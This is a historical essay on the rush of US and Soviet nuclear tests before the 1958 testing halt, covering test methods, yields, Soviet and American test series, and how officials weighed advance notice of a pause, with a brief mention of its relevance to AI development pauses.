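# The rush of US and Soviet nuclear tests before the November 1958 testing halt

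## Nuclear tests, the 1958 halt and its dates

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, conducted more nuclear tests than in any earlier year. The United States and Britain suspended testing on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union tested twice more before halting on 4 November, and none of the three tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The halt rested on public statements rather than a treaty, and each government could withdraw its own.

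*United States Nuclear Tests* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2015) lists 77 US tests in 1958, up from 32 in 1957 and 18 in 1956, and none in 1959 or 1960. Two in every five tests the United States had fired since 1945 took place in 1958. Many of the people who fired the 1958 tests expected a halt, and for the last ten weeks before it they knew its date. It is less clear whether the laboratories fired extra tests because of the date or only moved up tests they would have fired anyway. The answer matters today because anyone who proposes a pause in AI development has to decide whether to announce it in advance.

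### What a test was for

Testers called each explosion a shot. They planned and fired shots in groups called test series, each under one name, such as Hardtack I, the main US series in the Pacific in 1958.

Most shots served to prove a design. Of the 77 US shots of 1958, the U.S. Department of Energy classes 48 as "weapons related", its term for tests of a device intended for a particular weapon. Calculation was not enough, according to Time's *A History Of U.S. Testing*, because a radically new device might not explode at all, or might perform too poorly to justify its cost and weight. By the autumn of 1958, according to the magazine, the United States already had well-tested bombs from under one kiloton up to 20 megatons. The halt therefore threatened the next designs rather than the supply of working weapons.

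Those figures are yields, the energy each shot released, measured as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. They are given in tons, kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons. The largest US shot of 1958, Poplar, had a yield of 9.3 megatons, about 620 times as much, while several others that year had no nuclear yield.

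A shot with a small yield could still be important. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and the first, called the primary, is a fission bomb that sets off the second. Designers could fire a primary by itself, so a shot of a few kilotons might be a step towards a megaton weapon.

Testers call a shot a fizzle when its yield falls far below the design value. Quince, a weapons-related shot at Enewetak Atoll on 6 August 1958, produced no yield. The official list gives measured yields but not design yields, so it is often impossible to tell from the list alone whether a shot was a fizzle or a deliberately small device. A fizzle is especially awkward close to a deadline, because the designers have to find the fault and fire again to check the repair before the halt begins.

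Another 21 of the American shots in 1958 were safety tests. A nuclear weapon contains chemical explosive, which a crash or a fire might set off. The weapon is one-point safe if it gives practically no nuclear yield when that explosive goes off at one point by accident. *One-point safe criterion*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, puts the limit at a yield of two kilograms. Sponsors of safety tests hoped to show that no nuclear explosion would happen, but often one did. Coulomb-C, a safety test in Nevada in December 1957, gave 500 tons. By the yields in the official list, 14 of the 21 safety tests of 1958 exceeded two kilograms.

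The remaining eight were effects tests, which the Defense Department usually ran to learn what a nuclear explosion does to military equipment and defences. In one, Wahoo, testers put the device 500 feet under the sea off Enewetak in May 1958. In another, Teak, a rocket carried a 3.8-megaton device to a height of 77 kilometres that August.

### How crews fired a shot

The official list also records the method for every shot. The counts below are for US shots in 1958.

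| Method | What it involves | US shots, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Barge | The device explodes on a barge moored in the lagoon of a Pacific atoll | 26 |
| Balloon | The device hangs from a balloon | 12 |
| Tower | The device stands on a steel or wooden tower, at least 10 feet up | 10 |
| Tunnel | The device lies in a horizontal passage deep inside a mountain or mesa | 9 |
| Surface | The device stands on the ground or no more than 10 feet above it | 7 |
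| Shaft | The device lies at the bottom of a vertical hole | 6 |
| Rocket | A rocket carries the device up before it explodes | 5 |
| Underwater | The device explodes below the surface of the sea | 2 |
| Air drop | An aircraft drops the device | 0 |

Air drops belong in the table in spite of the zero, because British and Soviet crews relied on them heavily.

The test method affected how fast a laboratory could work. A tunnel shot needs miners, and the explosion wrecks at least part of what they have dug. A balloon shot destroys much less. Between 19 September and 30 October 1958 Los Alamos fired eight balloon shots over the same spot in Nevada, three of them within ten days of each other in mid-October. The method also affected fallout, since a fireball that stays clear of the ground draws up much less soil to fall back nearby. An explosion inside a mountain is harder to detect from abroad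 than one in the open air, and this difficulty became the main technical problem of the test-ban talks.

The six shaft shots were all safety tests, and the crews left the holes open at the top. Testers called this a Roman candle, after the beam of light that rose from the hole. Firing in open shafts reduced the amount of radioactivity that escaped, but some still did.

### Who ran the tests

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, ran both the tests and the two laboratories that designed the weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had built the wartime bombs. Livermore, in California, was founded in 1952 and was still called the University of California Radiation Laboratory. The laboratories tested in Nevada and at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority designed its weapons at Aldermaston. In the Soviet Union,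 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had a deliberately meaningless name, was responsible for this work.

Fallout, the radioactive material that comes down from an explosion, had made testing unpopular. Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that fallout from the American Bravo shot of 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of its crew, and that the AEC's own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. In January 1958 the United Nations received an appeal from 9,235 academics in 44 countries over the health effects of testing. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, cited the appeal with approval in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958).

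### The calendar of 1958

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The Soviet Union announces that it is suspending its tests and asks the United States and Britain to do the same |
| 1 July to 21 August | The Conference of Experts meets in Geneva |
| 22 August | President Eisenhower offers to stop testing for a year once talks begin; Britain makes a parallel announcement |
| 30 August | The Soviet Union agrees to open talks on 31 October |
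| 31 October | Talks open in Geneva; the United States and Britain stop testing |
| 3 November | The Soviet Union fires its last shot before the halt |

The Soviet suspension of 31 March came just after a large Soviet test series, and it had an escape clause. Khrushchev explained it to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, on 4 April: if the other nuclear powers went on testing, the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound. They did go on. (The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume III* dates the announcement to 27 March, but the Soviet decree itself and Khrushchev's letter both have 31 March.)

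The Conference of Experts was a technical meeting at which scientists from eight Eastern and Western countries broadly agreed that a test ban could be policed. As Burr and Montford summarise the report, the experts proposed a network of 170 control posts to detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide that a suspicious tremor required an on-site inspection. Still, both sides had signed the same conclusions, and Eisenhower made his offer the next day.

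### The offer of 22 August

In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower announced that the United States would withhold further testing "for a period of one year from the beginning of the negotiations" unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The offer depended on the other countries that had tested nuclear weapons accepting the idea of talks. American negotiators would be ready by 31 October.

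The one-year suspension did not depend on inspection or on progress in the talks. It covered both atomic and hydrogen weapons, with no exceptions for small shots, underground shots or safety tests. As part of an eventual agreement, the United States would extend the suspension one year at a time if it found, at the start of each year, that the inspection system was in place and working and that the parties were making satisfactory progress on larger arms control measures. The negotiators would settle separately how to treat explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

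The announcement on 22 August gave everyone ten weeks' notice before the halt was due to begin on 31 October. An earlier text, the U.S. Department of State's *Draft Presidential Statement*, set the start of the one-year halt at 1 October, only 40 days after the announcement. Secretary of State Dulles kept that date in his rewording, *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*. The final version tied the start to the talks instead, which added a month in which anyone could test.

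The offer did not discourage the rush. The United States promised to stop when the talks began but made no promise about the weeks before. It fired 40 of its 77 shots of the year in those weeks, most of them in the Nevada series Hardtack II. The exception for Soviet testing was hardly a deterrent either. On a strict reading, any Soviet shot after 22 August would have released the United States from its offer, but Soviet crews resumed on 30 September and the Americans still stopped on schedule. The president did not announce that his country was free of its obligation until after the Soviet shots of November, in Eisenhower (1958), *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, and even then he continued the suspension "for the time being".

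A Soviet diplomat sent the Soviet reply to the United Nations with Arkadev (1958), *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The Soviet government accepted 31 October, suggested Geneva, and wanted to finish within two or three weeks. It also wanted a permanent end to testing. In an accompanying interview with the newspaper *Pravda*, Khrushchev dismissed the one-year suspension as meaningless, saying that a year was exactly the time it took to prepare the next test series. This was propaganda, but the argument is serious. If he was right about the preparation time, a laboratory could fire everything it had ready before the deadline, spend the year preparing, and lose very little. He also complained that Britain had begun a new series on the day it declared itself ready to negotiate, and said that Western testing had released the Soviet Union from its promise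 of 31 March.

Khrushchev did not promise to stop testing on 31 October, the date set for the American and British halt. Cumming, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, noticed this at once. In his *Memorandum From Cumming (INR) to John Foster Dulles*, he pointed out that Khrushchev had left open both whether he would resume testing and whether he would join the one-year suspension. Soviet propaganda had earlier complained that 31 October was too late, so Cumming took Khrushchev's acceptance of the date without protest as a sign that he meant to test before then. But Cumming also noted that the Soviets usually tested in August and the autumn, so some of those tests might well have happened without a deadline.

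## The Soviet tests of January to March 1958

The Soviet suspension of 31 March took effect at once, so other countries had little chance to fire extra tests before it. Soviet testers might have had that chance, if their leaders told them in advance. They fired 15 shots between 4 January and 22 March, nine days before the government announced the suspension. American crews were by then preparing their Pacific series, which opened on 28 April.

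### The fifteen shots

Soviet crews tested devices at two sites. They fired the smaller ones at Semipalatinsk, on the Kazakh steppe, and most of the larger ones at Novaya Zemlya, a pair of large Arctic islands.

| Date | Site | Yield | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Semipalatinsk | 1.3 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 17 January | Semipalatinsk | 500 tons | Weapon development |
| 23 February | Novaya Zemlya | 860 kilotons | Warhead for the R-12 missile |
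| 27 February | Novaya Zemlya | 250 kilotons | Weapon development (hydrogen bomb) |
| 27 February | Novaya Zemlya | 1.5 megatons | Warhead for the R-13 missile |
| 13 March | Semipalatinsk | 1.2 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 13 March | Semipalatinsk | Under 1 ton | Unknown |
| 14 March | Semipalatinsk | 35 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 14 March | Novaya Zemlya | 40 kilotons | Basic research |
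| 15 March | Semipalatinsk | 14 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 15 March | Semipalatinsk | None | Unknown |
| 18 March | Semipalatinsk | 160 tons | Basic research |
| 20 March | Semipalatinsk | 12 kilotons | Weapon development |
| 21 March | Novaya Zemlya | 650 kilotons | Warhead for the R-12 missile |
| 22 March | Semipalatinsk | 18 kilotons | Weapon development |

The five shots at Novaya Zemlya released a total of about 3.3 megatons, while the ten at Semipalatinsk released only about 82 kilotons. Three of the Novaya Zemlya shots tested warheads for new missiles. The R-12 was a land-based medium-range missile that the Soviet Union later sent to Cuba. The R-13 was designed for submarines, and its warhead produced the largest yield of the series.

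The Soviet Union fired no shots for five weeks after 17 January, then fired 13 in four weeks, ten of them from 13 to 22 March. By the Soviet numbering, the shot of 4 January was the country's fiftieth, so the country had averaged about six a year until then. Aircraft dropped at least 12 of the 15 devices, which helps explain the fast pace, since an air drop needs no tower or tunnel.

The Soviet government seldom announced its tests, and outsiders knew of only part of the series. As late as 1986, *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985*, by Sands, Norris and Cochran, listed only eight of the 15 by date. American intelligence followed the hydrogen bomb tests closely. According to Sands and colleagues, the CIA had counted 11 Soviet thermonuclear tests from November 1955 to the end of February 1958, three of them in the last week of that February. US officials therefore knew well before the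 announcement that Soviet testing had sped up.

### The decree

The two chambers of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, met in the Kremlin on 31 March. The deputies passed a law on collective farms and approved a new government with Khrushchev as premier. Then Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, presented the suspension of tests. Speakers in favour included a lathe operator, a physicist, the chairwoman of a collective farm and a novelist. The deputies approved it unanimously. The Georgian party newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1958) printed the proceedings the next day.

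The decree's first article ends Soviet testing of "all kinds of atomic and hydrogen weapons", and the deputies state that they expect other nuclear powers to stop too. They also instruct the government to ask those powers for similar measures, so that tests would end "everywhere and for all time". An escape clause provides that the Soviet government will "of course" be free to act as its security requires if others test.

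The decree did not provide for inspection. It also gave no starting date, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958) on the day of the announcement. Khrushchev wrote to foreign leaders on 4 April that the suspension had begun on 31 March.

The escape clause was just as vague. The deputies did not specify how many foreign tests would release the Soviet Union or how long it would wait for an answer. The United States had announced its Pacific series months before, so the condition for resuming was almost certain to be met within weeks. Cumming pointed out in his later memorandum that the Soviets knew of the American schedule when they provided for a return to testing.

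Soviet leaders justified the suspension mainly by the danger of fallout. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, told the deputies that testing at the current rate would cause hereditary disease in several million people in each generation. The *Pacific Tribune*, a Canadian communist weekly, published his speech in English on 11 April 1958. According to the American Institute of Physics, in *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Kurchatov had already asked Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, in 1957 to write an article against the "clean" bomb that the Americans were developing. Sakharov calculated that radioactive carbon from one megaton of such a bomb would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years. By that figure, the Soviet tests of January to March, which totalled about 3.4 megatons, would eventually kill roughly 22,000 people.

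### The forecast in Washington

American officials expected the announcement. On 23 March, the day after the last Soviet shot, Secretary of State Dulles telephoned Eisenhower. The U.S. State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles* shows that he described credible reports that the Soviets would announce a suspension "after their present series of intensive tests". Dulles wanted the president to act before them by promising that the coming summer's tests would be the last of his administration.

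The two men met the next day with the heads of the Defense Department, the AEC and the CIA. According to Dulles, in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, the intelligence agencies now estimated that Khrushchev might make his announcement within two or three days. Most of the others opposed a matching American promise, and Dulles did not press for it. Khrushchev's government made the announcement a week after the meeting, a few days later than the agencies had estimated.

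Eisenhower did not make the forecast public. On 26 March a reporter said that Khrushchev had been hinting for weeks at a unilateral halt to testing, and asked whether the administration had any information that this was a real possibility. Eisenhower replied that anything was possible, but that he knew nothing about the possibility of a Soviet statement (Eisenhower 1958, *The President's News Conference*). His denial is hard to believe given Dulles's memorandum from two days earlier.

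Officials in Washington were also considering a halt of their own. On 18 March, while the Soviet tests were still under way, the CIA completed a paper on how a test moratorium starting in September 1958 would affect Soviet weapons. Public information was enough for people in both capitals to suspect that testing might soon stop.

### How others read the timing

The State Department replied within an hour. *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reported that American officials conceded the Soviet step was shrewdly timed, and that some Democrats in Congress complained the administration had let Moscow win a propaganda victory. An editorial of 3 April in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past said the West would look unwilling to disarm if it went on testing, but would appear to have given in if it stopped.

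The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958) for 1 April called the announcement "timed to embarrass the United States", whose own tests were about to start. It also described the announcement as an attempt to exploit disputes over nuclear weapons in Britain and West Germany, and to push the Americans into asking for less inspection. It did not mention the end of the Soviet series as a reason for the date.

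Western leaders complained about the timing of the Soviet promise to stop testing. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons on 1 April that the announcement followed "an extensive and accelerated series of Russian tests", came just before an American series and caught Britain in the middle of its own. Eisenhower (1958) made the same complaint a week later in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*. He wrote that the Soviet Union had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity" and was now promising in bold headlines not to test again, while adding in small type that it might. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter shows that he also wanted a propaganda answer. He liked a proposal for a conference at the United Nations because it might "make Khrushchev squirm", but he left it out of the letter. He proposed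 instead that technicians from both sides begin studying controls at once, which led to the Conference of Experts that summer.

In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1958), Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, gave a good answer to the charge of bad faith. He argued that the Soviet Union had proposed a joint suspension many months before, and that the tests Macmillan complained of would never have happened if the West had accepted. The dates partly support him. In December 1957 the Supreme Soviet had proposed that all three powers stop on 1 January 1958. Soviet crews fired the first of the 15 shots three days after that date, so none would have taken place if the three powers had agreed and kept their word.

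Gaitskell also worried that some country would always refuse to stop because it still had tests to make. Viscount Hinchingbrooke then took that position for Britain. He wanted it to complete its current series first, after which it would be "on all fours with the Russians" and could consider a suspension. Each government found it easiest to favour stopping when its own series was over, and the three series ended at different times.

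### Whether the Soviets hurried

Soviet leaders very likely held the announcement until the series was over. Dulles had heard beforehand that they would, and the reports reached him independently of any Western complaint about timing. It is much less clear that Soviet leaders sped up the tests, or added more, in order to finish before the announcement.

The pace in March is the best evidence that the Soviets rushed their tests. Ten shots in ten days suggests that the crew was working to a deadline. But testing early in the year was nothing new. Sands and colleagues list Soviet tests in March 1956 and a run of seven between 19 January and 16 April 1957. The 1958 series ended more than three weeks earlier in the year than the 1957 run. It was also faster, but by less than the full count suggests. Outsiders could date five shots in the 14 days from 3 to 16 April 1957 and six in nine days of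 March 1958. More devices may simply have been ready in 1958. Daylight may have mattered too, since the sun does not return to Novaya Zemlya until about the beginning of February.

The Soviet Union had political reasons to announce its testing halt at the end of March. The Supreme Soviet was in session to install Khrushchev as premier, which gave him an audience, and the halt would contrast with American testing only if he announced it before the US Pacific tests began. These dates could still have put pressure on the test crews, because any device not ready by late March would have had to wait or be tested after the announcement, undermining it.

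The Soviet documents give little evidence of when Khrushchev and his colleagues decided to stop testing. The decree bears only the date of its adoption. Gromyko introduced it as a proposal from the Council of Ministers, so the ministers had settled the matter before the deputies met. Khrushchev told Zhou Enlai the reverse, that the Supreme Soviet had decided and the government then acted to carry out its resolution, but he was following constitutional form and his account does not help date the decision. It could have come at any time between the December proposal and the reports that reached Dulles around 23 March. The leaders could have planned nearly the whole series around a decision made in January, but one made in mid-March could have affected only the last few shots. The decree, the speeches and Khrushchev's letter also do not show which tests the weapons ministry had planned at the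 start of the year, or whether it added or dropped any.

There is better evidence that the Soviet designers had not finished their work. Kurchatov assured the deputies that Soviet forces now had "all kinds of atomic and hydrogen weapons", but crews fired the R-12 and R-13 warheads again when testing resumed that autumn. Khrushchev said in August, in the interview that Arkadev sent to the United Nations, that the government had known the suspension might put it at a disadvantage to NATO. The government would have had less to lose if it had already tested everything it wanted.

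Some Americans concluded that the Soviets had never meant the suspension to last. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting* of the National Security Council, held that autumn, records that Allen Dulles, the CIA director and the secretary's brother, thought the Soviets were probably ready to continue testing when they announced the stop. Secretary Dulles called the announcement "phony", because Moscow could not have expected the Americans to cancel their tests. Allen Dulles was guessing, but Khrushchev's argument against the Western offer lends him some support. If a new series took a year to prepare, as Khrushchev maintained, then the Soviet crews who resumed on 30 September had started preparing about six months before the deputies voted to stop.

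## American and British tests from April to September 1958

Hardtack I opened on 28 April, four weeks after the Soviet suspension. Crews fired its last shot on 18 August, four days before Eisenhower offered a halt, so they had no public deadline to meet. Even so, the series grew from 25 planned shots to 35, and from March onwards the officials in charge were telling each other that it might be the last test series.

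### The plan of January

On 29 January Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, sent Eisenhower the test plan for the year. Eisenhower approved the Pacific part two days later but deferred a decision on the autumn series in Nevada. In a letter that June, the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) summarised what he had approved: 20 shots for the two laboratories and five effects tests for the Defense Department. The laboratories could fire up to two more "contingent" shots, depending on the results of certain others. The plan also included a demonstration of a "clean" bomb, designed to produce less fallout, in front of observers from the United Nations.

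According to *Notes from USAEC Meetings*, a later digest of the Commission's minutes, Strauss reminded his colleagues on 22 January that Eisenhower had asked them to drop some of the shots from the series. He thought the number stayed high because the Defense Department kept asking for more types of nuclear weapon.

The AEC planned its Pacific series, Hardtack I, expecting to hold another, Operation Trumpet, in the spring of 1959. A design that missed one series, or failed in it, could normally wait for the next. A halt before Trumpet would remove that second chance, and much of what the laboratories did in the summer of 1958 can be understood as an attempt to test or retest designs before a halt.

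### Dulles's proposal of 24 March

Eisenhower could have announced a halt to testing about five months ahead, before the largest American series to that point began. At a meeting on 24 March, Dulles proposed that the president promise two years without tests after the summer series, roughly the rest of his term. In Dulles's draft statement, Eisenhower would confirm the Pacific tests, declare that they would leave the country with "very great and flexible nuclear deterrent strength", and add that he saw no early need for more. The laboratories would continue their research, and if testing ever resumed, much of it could take place underground.

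Strauss strongly opposed the idea. So did Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, opposed it to some extent. Eisenhower asked whether he could make a more or less routine administrative announcement instead, but the others saw difficulties in that too. Dulles wrote that he was particularly impressed by Twining's warning that the allies might think the United States had become frightened. He also worried that a sudden announcement would embarrass Macmillan and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. Strauss had an alternative text, but Dulles thought it repeated existing American disarmament proposals and would do little for public opinion.

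The next day Strauss telephoned the White House to report that Dulles now agreed with him. According to *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, Strauss added that this left a vacuum, because the meeting had adopted neither paper. Dulles's written objections concerned how a promise would look abroad, not what the laboratories might do with five months' notice.

Strauss also doubted that a halt would win much goodwill. In a discussion that the State Department later published, he pointed out that even the goodwill gained from "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, had soon faded. At the same meeting James Killian, the president's science adviser, reported that a panel of experts had found that inspectors could monitor a halt and that the United States would lead the Soviet Union in warheads once Hardtack was over.

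### What the Bethe panel expected to be missing

Killian's panel was a working group of the National Security Council under Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University. It delivered its report on 27 March, three days after Dulles's proposal and four days before the Soviet announcement. The members considered a halt before the end of Hardtack "undesirable and practically not feasible". Three of the ten worked at Los Alamos or Livermore, and a fourth, General Alfred Starbird, directed the AEC's testing, so a halt could have stopped some members' own tests.

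The panel also estimated how far American designers would have got by the end of 1958, assuming that they completed Hardtack:

| Type of weapon or knowledge | State expected at the end of 1958 |
|---|---|
| Heavy warheads | Rather close to the best possible performance |
| Medium-weight warheads | Reasonably well advanced |
| Lightweight hydrogen warheads, for example for the submarine missile Polaris | Very significant improvements still possible, but only with more tests |
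| Cheap small weapons for the battlefield | Not explored enough for usable designs |
| Clean weapons of low yield | Not explored enough for usable designs |
| Effects of explosions at great heights and deep underground | Information lacking |

The gaps were mostly in quality and cost. The United States would have usable warheads for all the missiles it planned to stockpile early, and its designers could produce a warhead "of some yield" for most of the later ones. More tests would let them make those warheads much more powerful for their weight and make small weapons cheaper, largely through boosting. A boosted fission bomb contains a little hydrogen fuel, which helps it get more energy from the same amount of plutonium or uranium. The panel expected this work to need tests beyond those planned for 1958, so Hardtack could not have finished it even if every shot had succeeded.

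Designers could not easily finish the lightweight warheads with small or concealed tests. The panel thought they would probably have to fire a warhead at a substantial fraction of its full yield, such as a quarter, to prove it. A quarter of several hundred kilotons is far above the few kilotons at which tests become hard to detect.

These findings gave the laboratories a strong case for testing as much as possible before a halt, but they also make it less likely that one more series would have satisfied anyone. The panel judged that the limits to saving costly bomb material were set "more by ingenuity than by laws of nature". If so, the designers would always have had another test worth making. The members could not agree whether a halt would help or harm the United States militarily, partly because the Soviet Union would probably have warheads for most of its major needs by then as well.

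They predicted that if laboratory staff expected the halt to be temporary, they could keep working and build up a stock of designs to test when it ended. If the staff thought it permanent, the weapons groups would "certainly deteriorate rapidly". Eisenhower eventually offered a one-year halt, renewable under conditions, which was much closer to the first case.

### Hardtack I in the Pacific

According to Joint Task Force Seven's *Operation HARDTACK* (1958), each laboratory fired 15 devices and the Defense Department fired the other five. The laboratories concentrated on warheads for long-range missiles and on large bombs. The series released 35.6 megatons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, about ten times as much as the Soviet tests of January to March. The Oak, Poplar, Teak and Orange shots account for nearly three quarters of that. The last shot, Fig, yielded only 20 tons.

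Los Alamos tested at Enewetak and Livermore mainly at Bikini. Most devices exploded on barges, which made it easier to have them ready on time and limited contamination of the islands. The Defense Department set off two of its shots under water, near ships the Navy had moored at various distances. It set off its other three high in the atmosphere to learn how such explosions would affect incoming missiles, radio and radar.

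#### Teak and Orange

The two largest high-altitude shots nearly delayed the whole series. The Defense Department planned to launch Teak from Bikini on 16 April, but in March scientists estimated that its flash could burn the eyes of people up to about 350 miles away. Between 2,000 and 4,000 islanders lived close enough to be at risk, depending on whether the shot was fired by day or night. Starbird argued against a smaller warhead because it would not give the military the information it needed.

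Strauss questioned the hurry. He said he expected Hardtack to be the last series in the Pacific and understood why the military wanted the data, but the Commission had not even heard of the project six months earlier. On 7 April he met State and Defense Department officials. Dulles agreed with him that an injury to the islanders would threaten the rest of the series, and they settled on Johnston Island, which was far more isolated and lay between the Marshall Islands and Hawaii. The Defense Department reluctantly accepted the change.

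Starbird had estimated that moving the high-altitude tests from Bikini to Johnston Island would take five or six months. Crews took down the finished instrument stations at Bikini and rebuilt them on Johnston, and Teak was ready in less than four months. A rocket carried it up on 1 August. Because of a programming error, it burst directly above the island rather than several miles to the south. The explosion disrupted long-distance radio across much of the Pacific for hours. Orange followed on 12 August at a height of 43 kilometres. The Defense Department then cancelled a third high-altitude shot, despite the prospect of a testing halt. Starbird agreed, although clouds had kept the AEC's observers from collecting some important data.

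#### Finishing sooner

The builders had been short of time from the start. The AEC had moved the opening of Hardtack I from 1 May to 15 March, which left them about three months less than they had had for Redwing, the 1956 Pacific series with half as many shots. According to the Office of Test Operations' *Report of the Manager, Operation Hardtack, Phase I* (1958), welders, electricians and carpenters worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week. When a shipment of cable arrived late, supervisors helped to lay two million feet of it. The manager blamed the pressure on the earlier start, the size of the series and late specifications from the laboratories, which did not yet have a firm schedule for all their devices.

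Crews tested at a fast pace, firing seven shots in the nine days from 27 June to 5 July. Livermore moved its last four shots from Bikini to Enewetak. According to *Hardtack I*, a short history from Los Alamos (Meade, 2022), the weather at Enewetak was slightly better for testing and the move would shorten the series.

Eisenhower shortened it further by cancelling the demonstration for the United Nations. The AEC had planned to hold it after the shots at Johnston Island, probably in September, and the task force commander warned in July that it needed another two or three weeks of preparation. Meade attributes the cancellation to a lack of foreign interest and to fears at Los Alamos and the Defense Department that foreign scientists would learn secrets from the bomb debris. But there was some foreign interest, since six countries had accepted by 17 July and only the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia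 had declined. The State Department announced the cancellation on 26 July.

A failure could still cause delays. Quince, a very small device, produced no yield. Twelve days later, Livermore successfully fired Fig at Enewetak, with many of the same measurements of radiation and fallout.

### How 25 shots became 35

The growth of the series took place entirely at the laboratories:

| Type of shot | Approved in January | Fired |
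|---|---|---|
| Laboratory shots | 20, plus up to 2 contingent | 30 |
| Effects shots for the Defense Department | 5 | 5 |
| Demonstration for the United Nations | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 26 to 28 | 35 |

Even if the laboratories used both contingent shots, at least eight of the 35 were not in the January plan.

In the spring, officials did not know what kind of halt to expect. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, thought an agreement might ban everything except underground tests, so he wanted the laboratories to gain more experience with them. At a meeting on 16 April, Starbird agreed that this was urgent but warned that the AEC should not seem to be hurrying because of a coming agreement. Either a complete halt or a ban on all but underground tests would have ended large tests in the Pacific, so Hardtack was the obvious opportunity to conduct them before a halt.

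In May the Defense Department was anxious to fire two air-defence weapons with live nuclear warheads from Eglin, an Air Force base in Florida, by 1 September, because a testing halt might begin that year. Dulles had suggested in April that such tests take place before that date, and the CIA had assumed a September date in its March paper on a halt. On 21 May Starbird told the commissioners that he thought the Florida tests desirable, but he feared that the United States "may be accelerating too many weapons tests" to meet the September date. None of the year's 77 shots took place in Florida.

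A week later Starbird himself proposed two more shots for Hardtack, plus another contingent one. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission (1958) for 28 May record that John Floberg doubted Eisenhower would agree, since the president was known to be worried about the number of shots and the fallout. Harold Vance expected no trouble, given the international mood, because Hardtack might be the last series. The prospect of a halt thus made extra tests easier to approve as well as more attractive to the laboratories. The new shots would raise the energy from fission, which produces most of the fallout, from about 8 megatons to 8.4.

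The commissioners returned to the subject on 12 June. By then crews had fired 15 shots, and several new devices had performed badly. Strauss thought it quite likely that Hardtack would be the last series before the three powers agreed to stop testing. He therefore wanted to carry out any test that the laboratories considered important, "without regard to the total number of shots", although less than five months earlier he had complained that there were too many. He also didn't want the failures to make the designers more cautious.

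Libby asked the others not to record him as approving the extra shots. He said the laboratories had not yet analysed some of their data from earlier series, which might be one reason some of the new devices had disappointed. He thought they should study those results before firing more. If he was right, the rush left the laboratories less time to learn from each shot. His objection deserves weight because he supported testing in general and had been pressing for more of it underground.

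Floberg agreed with Strauss, but he wanted the Commission to tell the president that the prospect of a halt was its main reason for requesting more shots. In the declassified text of the letter, dated the same day, the AEC instead said that several devices had produced "very disappointing results" and needed follow-up tests. It also cited recent research at the laboratories and a special Defense Department request for certain weapons early. Eisenhower approved the additions on 13 June. Censors removed the list of added shots from the published copy, so it is impossible to match each one with a reason.

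The two explanations are fairly compatible. Designers would have wanted to repeat a failed test in any year, but without the threat of a halt they could have waited for Operation Trumpet the following spring. Many of the added shots were therefore probably tests brought forward. The minutes do not show this for all of them, and some of the designs might never have been tested if the Commission had kept to its earlier limit.

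#### The "tack on" remark

The best-known evidence of a rush dates from 10 July, when Eisenhower was in Ottawa with Dulles. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that they discussed the growing foreign pressure to stop testing. Eisenhower said he was inclined to tell the AEC that a political decision was probably coming soon, and that it should therefore "tack on" to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really considered necessary.

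The remark is good evidence of the president's attitude. In the winter he had asked for fewer shots, and now he was ready to invite more because he expected to stop. It is weaker evidence of why Hardtack I was so large, since he had approved the extra shots four weeks earlier and crews had already fired 25 before he spoke. In late August McCone (1958), who had succeeded Strauss in July, went through the year's approvals for Eisenhower in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*. He mentioned the extension of 13 June and no later one for the Pacific series.

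The AEC considered adding more tests by moving some shots forward from the autumn series in Nevada, which Eisenhower had also approved on 13 June. On 14 August, Starbird reported that this was impossible because the devices would not be ready until October.

Hardtack I ended with Fig on 18 August, four days before Eisenhower's announcement, so some accounts are wrong to say that American scientists added the ten shots after the announcement. The shots that the AEC added after it were for Nevada. The Defense Department asked for one more large test at Enewetak, of a missile warhead, but McCone and Eisenhower agreed on 27 August to drop it.

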